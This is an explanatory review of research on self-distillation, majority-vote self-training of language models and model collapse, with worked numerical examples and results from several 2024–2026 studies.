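Mobahi and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in experiments. When they fitted 11 noisy points from a sine wave, self-distillation first improved the curve and then flattened it. They also ran more than ten rounds with standard image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the original training labels fell with each round, while accuracy on new images rose at first and then declined. Earlier researchers had stopped after one or two rounds, so they saw only the improvement.

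The proof shows how a model can improve without new information, but only if the penalty suits the task. If the jagged pattern had been the truth and the smooth one the noise, every round would have removed mostly signal. The proof also uses soft predictions as targets, without hardening them.

### When a retrained student beats its teacher

Mobahi and colleagues refit the model to the inputs it had already seen. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) considers a teacher whose training data are no longer available. The teacher labels fresh inputs, and a student trains on those labels alone. Both use ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

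The student can do better or worse than its teacher. If the teacher's penalty was already too strong, a second round of shrinkage can't help and may do harm. Dang and colleagues therefore combine the two models' predictions:

(1 − ξ) × teacher + ξ × student

Let R_T and R_S be the mean squared errors of teacher and student, and let C be the average product of their errors. The best weight is then

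ξ = (R_T − C) / (R_T + R_S − 2C)

and the combination has an error of R_T − (R_T − C)² / (R_T + R_S − 2C), which is never higher than either model's own.

Suppose that R_T = 1, R_S = 1.2 and C = 1.05. The student is worse than the teacher, and the best weight is −0.5. The combination is 1.5 times the teacher's prediction minus half the student's, and its error is 0.975. The student is still useful because it shows which way further shrinkage moves the predictions, so the combination can move them the opposite way.

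Dang and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, the best combination beats the teacher for almost every pair of penalties, even when the fresh inputs come from a different distribution. It can also beat both models in logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes. But they also show that the teacher's predictions and the unlabelled inputs do not determine the best weight, so choosing it requires a small set of true labels. More unlabelled data does not remove that requirement, and at a fixed penalty it can make the combination worse.

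### Sharpening as access to existing knowledge

Defenders have a different argument for language models. When the answer is short, picking the most probable option gives the benefit of hardening without any training, but when the response is long, that option may be very hard to find, so training could help.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* bases its reply to the information argument on the difficulty of finding a model's most probable response. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient algorithm can always do it unless P = NP. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, can miss it. In the earlier example of texts that start with "a" or "b", greedy decoding starts with "a" and produces a text with probability 0.06, although the only text that starts with "b" has probability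 0.4.

Greedy decoding finds the best response when that response has a probability above one half, because each of its tokens must then have a probability above one half at its position. Training therefore only has to raise the best response's probability above one half. The simplest method in the paper samples N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest probability under the original model, and fine-tunes on those. This moves the computation for the search from every later use of the model into a single training run.

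For this to work, the samples must include the best response often enough. The paper measures this with a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = E[ 1 / π(y*(x) | x) ]

Here y*(x) is the model's most probable response to prompt x, π is the original model, and the average is over prompts. If the most probable response always has a probability of 0.01, C_cov is 100, which is also the average number of samples needed to see it once. If that probability is 0.5 for half the prompts and 0.001 for the other half, C_cov is 501. A few prompts where even the most probable response is rare can therefore account for most of C_cov.

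The paper proves that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and checks their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C_cov/ε², where ε is the share of prompts on which it may fail. Best-of-N training comes close to this limit. Since C_cov can grow exponentially with response length, the guarantee is useful only for models that already produce their best responses fairly often. Reinforcement learning that actively explores unusual responses can avoid the limit for some simple model classes.

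Coverage concerns the most probable response, which may be wrong. The argument therefore also depends on more probable responses being more likely to be correct. Defenders and critics both expect sharpening to end at an answer to which the model already assigns high probability, but they disagree about how often that answer is correct.

The paper's evidence comes from models available in 2024. Across seven models and six reasoning tasks, correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples always beat a single random sample, but it did not always beat greedy decoding. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, partly because a weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, and partly because the most probable responses were short and left out the reasoning.

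Fine-tuning on the selected responses kept some of the benefit. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, the accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose in relative terms by 19 per cent on a set of competition maths problems, 12 per cent on logic questions and 2 per cent on school arithmetic. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers trained only the combinations that had looked promising beforehand and reported the best point in each run.

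### New knowledge from demonstrations

The information argument need not apply to self-distillation with extra context, because the context can come from outside the model. The clearest demonstration is a test by Shenfeld and colleagues, who collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the training data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended. Only the teacher had the relevant text in its context. Some test questions were directly about the articles, while others depended on them indirectly, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

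| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91 | 100 |

The student was almost as accurate without the article as the original model was with it. Everything it learned about the disasters came from the articles, and training on the self-made targets put that content into its parameters.

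Self-distillation can also protect abilities the model already has. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on medical questions whose reference answers contained no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and cut its average response from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens, because it taught the model to imitate short answers. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent and shortened the average response only to 4,180 tokens. When another model learned three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation but quickly lost them with supervised fine-tuning.

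A gain in accuracy could still come from sharpening alone. Shenfeld and colleagues tested for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Sharpening tends to raise pass@1 but lower pass@k for large k, because the model loses its rarer solutions. Self-distillation raised pass@k at every k up to 128.

These benefits depend on how well the model uses its context. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter student did worse than with supervised fine-tuning, while 7- and 14-billion-parameter students did better by four and seven points, respectively. Training also took about four times as long. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the method treats the teacher's distribution as the complete solution at each token, so the student also learns the teacher's quirks. Some of Shenfeld and colleagues' students began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had been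 given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevented this.

### Learning from test results and error messages

Hübotter and colleagues get their outside information from automatic checks. Their main baseline was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others to the same question. GRPO uses only a measure of how well a program did, whereas the self-teacher can use the error message to adjust the probability of each token.

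Qwen3-8B scored 27.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, before training. GRPO raised its score to 41.2 per cent, and self-distillation raised it to 48.8 per cent. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated responses. The student also surpassed its teacher's initial accuracy, which was possible because the teacher's weights improved along with the student's and each new attempt brought new feedback.

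The students' scores depended on what information the teacher saw. After 60 training steps, students reached 39.9 per cent when the teacher saw only the test output, 42.6 when it saw only a successful program by the same model, and 48.3 when it saw both. Adding the student's failed attempt lowered the score to 44.5 and made the student's output less varied. The model itself wrote the successful programs, but the unit tests had identified them as successful.

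Self-distillation also worked where the checker reported only right or wrong and the teacher received a successful response to the same question. Its average accuracy across science questions and tool use was 70.2 per cent, against 66.6 for GRPO, and its responses were less than a third as long. GRPO scored higher on biology with both of the models tested. The results again depended on model size. The advantage over GRPO was slight for the smallest models, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with self-distillation.

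### Code without a verifier

In these experiments, people or programs supplied demonstrations, articles or test results. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used none of these in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They sampled solutions to programming problems from a model at a chosen temperature and truncation setting, then fine-tuned the model on those samples with ordinary cross-entropy, without running the programs or filtering out wrong ones. Scores on LiveCodeBench v6 rose substantially for six models from three families.

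This is the hardest result for critics to explain, since the training uses no outside information about the problems. It is consistent with the argument that training on exact samples does not change the model on average, because changing the temperature and truncating make the samples inexact. One possible reason this helps with code is that programs are long and a single bad token can break one. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking the program, there is a 37 per cent chance that the program contains no such token. If truncation halves the risk per token, that chance rises to 61 per cent. On this explanation, the training makes the model less likely to produce rare, damaging tokens, but does not teach it to solve new problems. The developer may still add a little outside information by choosing a temperature and truncation that work.

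Other methods check the model's outputs before training on them. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) has the model verify its own candidate solutions and trains only on those it accepts. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) accepts only programs that pass a strict execution check. With that check, gains accumulated from round to round, and the trained model beat a supervised one on all 25 held-out tasks. The size of the gain depended on the checker's precision, the share of accepted programs that were correct.

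*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds the same relationship more widely, with self-improvement strongest when it uses formal verifiers and weakest when a model relies on its own assessment. So although unfiltered training on code shows that self-made targets can help without a checker, it gives little reason to expect the gains to keep growing over many rounds.

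### Which gains hold up

By August 2026, on-policy self-distillation had been the subject of more than 200 papers. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, reviewed its use for mathematical reasoning, mostly in versions where the teacher reads a reference solution. They accept that the original method matched or beat GRPO on maths problems while generating one response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, where GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000 each. The reduction in computation is smaller than these figures suggest, because a training step on an 8-billion-parameter model took 20.6 seconds with self-distillation and 11.2 with GRPO.

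They are more doubtful about small improvements in test scores. One extra correct answer in an AIME competition raises a score by more than three points, and two runs of the same model can differ by as much as 15. Qwen models can also improve when trained on random rewards, an effect that researchers have not found in Llama or Olmo models. By this standard, the results on Olmo are some of the best evidence for self-distillation. They include the medical result of Shenfeld and colleagues and a chemistry result from Hübotter and colleagues, who raised Olmo3-7B-Instruct's score from 22.8 to 80.0 per cent, while the better of two GRPO runs reached 57.5 per cent.

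The "one symptom" in the review's title is collapse, meaning a loss of variety in the solutions a model can produce. Robert and Qader describe a study in which self-distillation raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-8B from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6 to 78.5. The teacher's context in that study was a correct solution sampled from the model itself, so common solutions were more likely to serve as demonstrations, which made them more common still. Shenfeld and colleagues found no such loss, possibly because they used expert demonstrations from outside the model.

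Some of this narrowing occurs in any reinforcement learning or repeated self-training, but Robert and Qader attribute part of it to the teacher's input. A teacher given the full solution assigns more probability to tokens that the solution implies and less to words of deliberation such as "wait", which the student still needs when it searches for a solution itself. In one study, such teachers lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17 per cent in relative terms, although they helped models tuned only to follow instructions.

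Robert and Qader conclude that extra context helps only if the student could work out the same information itself when answering. Two comparisons support this. In one, a critique that rewrote only the student's wrong steps beat a full reference solution by 5.27 points. In the other, the student scored 63.0 per cent with no extra context, 59.5 when the teacher was given only the final answer, and 71.3 with step-by-step hints. The second comparison used a stronger model as the teacher, so it may not apply to self-distillation.

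Newer results do not fit this rule well. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the teacher's scores are higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones. Its measure was the AUC, the chance that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for a useless score. On AIME 2025, with written explanations as the context, the AUC was 0.505. Adding the scores to reinforcement learning left accuracy between 24.2 and 33.9 per cent, against 64.2 per cent with rewards for correct answers alone. On biology questions, the context was the gold answer, which Robert and Qader rank as the riskiest kind. The AUC was between 0.813 and 0.924, and accuracy improved by 26.8 to 28.0 per cent. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't show that answers make better context than explanations. They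 do suggest checking whether a teacher's scores track correctness before training on them, whatever the context.

The length of training also matters. In *Beyond Imitation*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran Hübotter and colleagues' method for longer, with successful responses as the context, and its scores on materials science questions eventually fell sharply. In incorrect responses, the loss pushed harder on the valid steps before the first error than on the sentence that contained the error, so much of the training was making sound reasoning resemble the reference. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the full solution with a short corrective idea and applied the loss only from the first wrong sentence onwards, which raised scores and prevented the late decline. Hübotter and colleagues had reported the highest accuracy reached within five hours of training, which would not reflect a later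 decline.

Evidence on forgetting is also divided. Self-distillation caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, but in a study that Robert and Qader review, it caused more forgetting than GRPO when a model learned a series of tasks. Hübotter and colleagues found that it caused less forgetting than GRPO after training on a single task. Average accuracy on unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 per cent with self-distillation and to 41.8 per cent with GRPO. That difference is small, and a series of tasks gives a model more chance to drift. Robert and Qader suggest that self-distillation falls between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, but they present this as a conjecture.

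## Do wrong self-made labels cancel out or add up?

Majority-vote training has produced a result that is hard to explain by sharpening alone. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, without showing it the answers. Before training, the majority answer among 64 responses was correct on 66.4 per cent of the problems. Sharpening could have raised the accuracy of single responses from 46.7 per cent to about that level. After training, single responses were correct 83.4 per cent of the time and the majority answer 85.2 per cent.

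Training could not turn many wrong majority answers into right ones if the model learned about each problem separately. He and colleagues and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) prove that training would then only make the model more likely to give the answer it already gives most often. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the majority vote would also add no information about whether a response is correct. So when training does correct many wrong majority answers, the correction must come from the other problems.

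### Rewards that are right by luck

Zuo and colleagues offered a different explanation, which they call the "lucky hit". Only responses that match the label earn a reward, so a wrong response correctly gets zero even when the label is also wrong, as long as the two answers differ. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the first majority-vote labels were right only 37 per cent of the time, but 92 per cent of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6 per cent of responses, so most wrong responses did not match the label and correctly got zero.

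But mostly accurate rewards can still teach the wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 10 per cent of its responses, gives its most common wrong answer in 16 per cent, and scatters the rest among other wrong answers. If the most common answer becomes the label, 74 per cent of the rewards are right. Yet the only responses rewarded are wrong, so the update still moves probability away from the correct answer. Lucky hits limit the damage, but they don't explain how training could correct the model's most common answer.

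### How a batch outvotes a wrong label

Reinforcement learning adds up the gradients from a batch of problems before it changes the shared parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) propose in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the model's output on each problem therefore changes mostly because of the other problems' gradients.

The researchers measured how much a problem's own gradient affects the model's output on that problem, compared with the gradients of other problems. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the output on that problem less than twice as much as a step along another problem's gradient. On two Qwen3 models, in batches of 64 or 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for 0.09 to 0.38 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in a batch of 64, it accounted for 0.83 per cent.

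A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem. What matters is the sum of all the errors in the batch. To study that sum, Wilson and colleagues compare two updates computed from the same responses, one with majority-vote labels and one with gold labels. They write the first as

G_vote = (1 − β) G_gold + E

where E is perpendicular to the gold update. They call β shrinkage, because it is the fraction of the gold update that voting fails to deliver. While β is below 1, shrinkage acts much like a smaller learning rate. The length of E relative to the gold update, R, measures misdirection, which turns the update towards something the gold labels would not have taught.

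Errors from wrong labels matter more when they point in the same direction. Suppose each problem's gold gradient points one unit east, 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label adds an error of five units. If each error points north or south at random, the errors partly cancel, and their typical total grows only with the square root of their number. If they all point north, their total grows in proportion to the number of problems, as the gold update does.

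| Problems in the batch | Typical angle from the gold update, errors random | Angle from the gold update, errors all north |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41° | 56° |
| 100 | 15° | 56° |
| 10,000 | 1.6° | 56° |

Errors of the second kind are coherent errors, which push the shared parameters in the same direction across many problems. Real gradients have far more than two dimensions and also differ between problems under gold labels, so Wilson and colleagues measure coherence by ρ, the average alignment between pairs of gradients. It is 0 when the gradients share no direction and 1 when they are identical. If a fraction ε of the B problems in a batch have wrong labels, then

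R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and the gold gradients, and ρ_e and ρ_g are their coherences. If ρ_e is zero, R falls towards zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. If ρ_e is positive, R never falls below ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

The researchers measured a ρ_g of about 0.022 on problems that Qwen3-4B-Base's majority got right. At that value, if half the labels are wrong and the errors are as large as the gold gradients but incoherent, R is 0.61 for 16 problems, 0.28 for 256 and 0.05 for 10,000. If the errors are instead as coherent as the gold gradients, R approaches 0.5 as the number of problems grows.

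### Comparing the two updates

Even two gold updates point in noticeably different directions when they come from different problems. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the problems in half and compared the vote update from one half with the gold update from the other. They used the cosine of the angle between the updates, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine was 0.834 between the vote and gold updates, 0.842 between two gold updates and 0.831 between two vote updates. Dividing 0.834 by the geometric mean of the other two values removes the noise from having few problems and gives about 1.

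Across five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the corrected cosine ranged from 0.997 to 1.013 (estimates can exceed 1 by chance). The evidence is weaker for the two Llama models, whose 95 per cent intervals extend down to 0.921 and 0.940.

The errors were also about as incoherent as the theory requires. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the errors of two problems was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for completely random rewards. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems that the researchers could compare, but the full vote update still raised the expected accuracy on 82 per cent of those 76. Nearly all of the update's benefit on these problems came from the rest of the batch.

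Even the wrong label's own contribution was slightly positive on average. One likely reason is that training on a majority vote teaches the model some correct behaviour even when the voted answer is wrong. A response with no readable final answer gets no reward under either kind of label, so training on either teaches the model to finish its work and state an answer. In the parallel run with gold labels, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67 to 84 per cent in the first eight steps, while the majority's accuracy on the training problems hardly changed. Part of the direction the two updates share may therefore have little to do with mathematics.

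### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

Wilson and colleagues corrupted gold rewards in two ways to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their structure. The first flipped each reward at random with probability ε. A reward r then has an expected value of (1 − 2ε)r + ε. The method subtracts the average reward for each problem, so the constant ε drops out and the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the gold one. At a flip rate of 30 per cent, the expected update is 40 per cent as long as the gold one and points in the same direction.

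The second method used a rule to flip about the same number of rewards, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. Training on every problem then pushed the model toward short responses.

| Reward, on the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses | Rewards that differ from gold (%) | Corrected cosine with the gold update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9.8 | 1.003 |
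| Random flips | 20.4 | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8 | 1.036 |
| Flips by length | 9.7 | 0.773 |
| Flips by length | 20.4 | 0.287 |
| Flips by length | 31.4 | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 0.997 |
| Vote for the answer with the highest self-certainty | 23.3 | 0.975 |
| Match with one randomly chosen response | 18.9 | 0.961 |

When a fifth of the rewards were wrong, random flips left the update's direction intact, while the length rule turned it by about 73 degrees. When nearly a third were wrong, the length rule made the update point slightly away from the gold update. Self-certainty fell a little short because it favours confident answers on every problem, whether or not they are right.

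In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a related test over whole training runs, replacing some gold labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer to each problem. These errors differ from problem to problem, though they aren't random. Most models learned almost as well with 30 per cent of the labels replaced, and Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70 per cent replaced. Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which are rare in ordinary training text. The variation in the errors therefore seems to limit the harm, but it does not protect every model.

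### Why gold labels still end ahead

The two updates match closely at a given set of parameters, but two long training runs using them ended in different places. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of label on the same sequence of problems and tested it on MATH-500, which was almost entirely separate from the training data. After 20 steps, single-response accuracy had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 responses had risen from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with votes, but to 84.5 with gold labels.

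Training on majority-vote labels thus recovered about 90 per cent of the gain in single-response accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. The model mostly learned to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting, as the sharpening account predicts.

Training also corrected some wrong majority answers. Among the 134 hardest problems in the test set, 66 started with a wrong majority answer, and 13 of these (about 20 per cent) had a right one by step 20. By comparison, 7 per cent switched when the researchers drew new samples from the same model. Only three of the other 68 went from right to wrong. The model had not trained on any of the 134 problems, so the corrections must have come from what it learned on others.

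This confirms that the mechanism exists, but not that it explains the whole rise from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. Zuo and colleagues used a different model and trained it on the test problems themselves for ten passes, so their result cannot be compared directly with the much smaller gain on new problems.

Errors might also build up from one step to the next. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for gold gradients. The total error grew slightly faster than it would in a random walk. A larger batch would not remove a small bias that every step shares, and doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap with gold labels.

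Wilson and colleagues' main comparison also leaves out many of the hardest problems, because it covers only the 164 of 256 problems where gold labels gave some signal. If all 16 responses to a problem are wrong, gold labels give them equal rewards and the gold gradient is zero, but a vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. When they included the other 92 problems, the corrected cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985, but misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The extra errors had little shared direction, but they made the update noisier.

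### False majorities on hard problems

Harder problems produce more false majorities. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of false majorities rises sharply from MATH-500 to AMC, another US competition, and again to AIME. Figures from Zuo and colleagues show the same pattern, with the starting model's majority answer wrong on about a third of MATH-500 and 63 per cent of AIME 2024.

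By the formula above, more errors need not ruin training as long as they stay incoherent. But hard problems also weaken the gold signal that is supposed to outweigh those errors. On problems with a wrong majority, Wilson and colleagues measured a gold coherence (ρ_g) of only 0.0066. The shared part of the gold gradients starts to dominate at a batch size of roughly 1/ρ_g, which is about 150 for these problems and about 45 for problems with a right majority. The floor for coherent errors also rises as ρ_g falls.

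Training results fit this pattern. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level and by 16.8 on the hardest, where it went from 22.3 to 39.2 per cent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent, though five other models improved, mostly by a few points. Multiple-choice questions have few possible wrong answers, so wrong answers scatter less and lucky hits are rarer. A preference for one option letter would also cause the same error on many questions.

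### The same answer to every problem

The extreme case of a coherent error is a model that gives the same answer to everything. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority-vote labels. Its accuracy improved at first but fell after about 500 steps, and by step 846 it answered 0 to every problem. In one case, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Because every sampled response also ended in 0, the vote was unanimous and each response received the full reward.

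Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found the same failure in mathematics in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems, with 16 problems per step and 32 responses to each. For the first 400 to 600 steps, accuracy on other tests rose about as quickly as it did when training with gold labels. Accuracy then fell, just as agreement with the majority answer suddenly jumped. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with a few meaningless words and the answer 1.

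Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every problem is an optimal solution under a voting reward, because identical answers always agree. It is also easy to represent with parameters shared across problems. Learning a particular wrong answer to one geometry problem has little effect on other problems, but a habit of writing 1 at the end can raise the reward on all of them. Once 1 wins the vote on a few problems, training on those votes makes the model more likely to write 1 on the others, so 1 wins more votes. Errors that began independently could become coherent in this way. Nobody has traced the gradients through such a collapse, however, so this account of how it starts remains a conjecture.

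The two studies cover different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues' comparisons stop at step 20, after the model had trained on 5,120 problems, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model began to decline after between 6,400 and 9,600. Wilson and colleagues also report that the variety of their model's outputs rose sharply after step 15, and they did not analyse what followed. Their finding that errors stayed incoherent for 20 steps is therefore compatible with a later collapse. Batch size may also matter, since a batch of 16 problems is too small for the shared gold signal to dominate in any of the models where Wilson and colleagues measured it.

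Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked, which they detected using gold labels for 1 per cent of the data. Another was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without gold labels by how strongly the responses agreed. Training on that third stayed stable for three passes and reached about the same accuracy as training on the full set with gold labels.

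The remaining method computed the majority-vote labels once, from the starting model. Freezing the labels this way made training more stable, with similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues argue that labels should come from the current model, which seems to conflict with this result. At step 20, the starting model's labels were right on 33 per cent of problems and the current model's on 35 per cent, but the starting model's labels delivered only 63 per cent of the gold update, against 98 per cent for the current model's. Both findings can hold, because frozen labels make each step less effective but stay fixed if the model drifts towards a constant answer.

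### Checking the votes with a tool

A model's own votes generally cannot show that the majority is wrong, as Wang and colleagues point out, so Liao and colleagues added an outside check. A second language model turns each response's reasoning into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the program's result matches the response's final answer, that response counts as more than one vote, typically five.

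Suppose six of ten responses answer A and four answer B, and a response that passes the check counts for five votes instead of one. If one A response and three B responses pass, A gets 5 + 5 = 10 votes and B gets 1 + 15 = 16. B becomes the label although fewer responses gave it.

Liao and colleagues tested five models on three sets of maths problems, and the tool check beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Most of the gains were modest. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 15.8 to 20.8 per cent on AIME 2024, a difference of one or two problems out of 30, and from 73.0 to 74.6 per cent on MATH-500. The same checking model without an interpreter reached 18.3 per cent on AIME, so running the code accounted for part of the gain. When the model in training did its own checking with the tool, it reached 16.7 per cent.

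The check was only about 73 per cent accurate, and it worked best when used to give extra votes to responses that passed. Discarding every response that failed was less reliable because it also threw away correct ones. Letting the model use the tool while solving the problems, and then voting on the results, lowered accuracy. Liao and colleagues suggest that the votes mixed errors in reasoning with errors in using the tool.

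The largest improvement came on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Plain majority voting lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 per cent, while voting with a logic solver raised it to 78.5. Each puzzle had two characters and only four possible solutions, so a correct translation into logic nearly determines the answer, and the solver's label is then close to a gold label.

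These experiments used small sets of problems and did not test whether checking prevents the constant answer. Under the method's rules, checking can help only while some responses still give the correct answer. In the sucrose example, a program that returned 68.4 would not match the final answer of 0, so the response would get no extra votes. But if all the responses answer 0, then 0 is the only candidate and still wins. The checks could also add coherent errors of their own, for instance if the checking model can translate only certain styles of solution, and Liao and colleagues did not measure this.

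### One problem many times, or many problems once

Batch size and the number of repetitions help explain why experiments on majority voting seem to contradict each other. When a model trains on a single problem, that problem's gradient causes the whole change. No other problem can counteract a wrong label, so the model usually becomes more confident in its first answer, as in the single-problem runs of He and colleagues. In batches of eight problems, a problem's own gradient still caused between 3 and 10 per cent of the change on the Qwen3 models and 30 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In batches of 128, it caused about 0.1 per cent on the Qwen3 models.

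Repetition can undo the advantage of a large batch. If a wrong label adds the same error every time its problem comes up, the total after 80 passes is 80 times that error, whereas 80 unrelated errors of the same size would typically add up to about nine times as much as one. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes over the AIME problems, so the cancellation that Wilson and colleagues describe probably doesn't explain that result.

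Small sets have a different protection. Once all the responses to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, and the gradient for that problem is zero. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this is why training on the 30 AIME problems levelled off without a collapse. The model may have settled on some wrong answers, but little gradient was then left to change it. A large set keeps providing problems on which the responses disagree. At first this helps, because the errors on different problems partly cancel and useful methods spread. If training continues, however, it keeps rewarding any habit that produces agreement, including one that ignores the problem.

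What the model already knows also affects which of these outcomes it reaches. In Rahman and colleagues' majority-vote runs, only models with extra mathematical training improved and stayed stable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct made no lasting gains on maths, and in the experiment with replaced labels a Llama model fitted wrong answers almost as quickly as right ones. In separate runs on only eight maths problems, many of the Llama model's correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them. The researchers then trained the base version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama on more mathematical text and worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After this, majority-vote training improved its results on maths problems and on science problems it had not trained on.

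## Are overconfidence and collapse built into repeated self-training?

Repeated self-training can damage a model in three ways. The model can lose variety, as rare answers disappear from its output; it can lose accuracy; and it can become overconfident, as its confidence rises more than its accuracy. Discussions of collapse often combine these problems, but one can happen without the others. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 on every question, and that answer is correct 60 per cent of the time. If hardening raises the probability to 1, the model always gives its top answer and is still right 60 per cent of the time. It has lost variety and become overconfident without losing accuracy.

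Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training on its own output and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, took the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because they use the word only for error that keeps growing.

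### How resampling loses rare outcomes

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output. They describe an early stage, in which the model loses the rare parts of the original data, and a late stage, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety. The main cause is that each model trains on a finite dataset.

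In the four-answer question, for example, the first model gives answers A to D probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.08, 0.02). Each new model's probabilities are the frequencies among ten answers drawn from the previous model. D has an 82 per cent chance of being missing from the first ten draws. If those draws are seven As, two Bs and one C, the next model has probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0). Neither it nor any later model can produce D, and C now has a 35 per cent chance of being lost in the next round. Eventually only one answer is left, and each answer's chance of being that one equals its starting probability.

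The process does not favour A. Averaged over many runs, the probability of every answer stays at its starting value, which agrees with the zero expected gradient of exact samples. Each run still loses variety. If B is correct, average accuracy remains at 30 per cent, but three runs in ten end with a model that is always right and the other seven with a model that is always wrong. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats recursive training as such a random walk and finds that any bias in the fitting speeds up the collapse.

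The number of samples, M, determines how fast variety disappears. The chance that two answers drawn from the model differ starts at 0.54, and each round multiplies its expected value by 1 − 1/M. With ten samples, the expected value halves in about seven rounds; with 1,000, it takes about 700. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that total collapse is no practical threat to models trained on web text, because with around a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing it. Rare outcomes are more likely to disappear, and they do expect some rare data to be lost. An outcome that appears on average once per dataset has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the next one, however large the dataset is.

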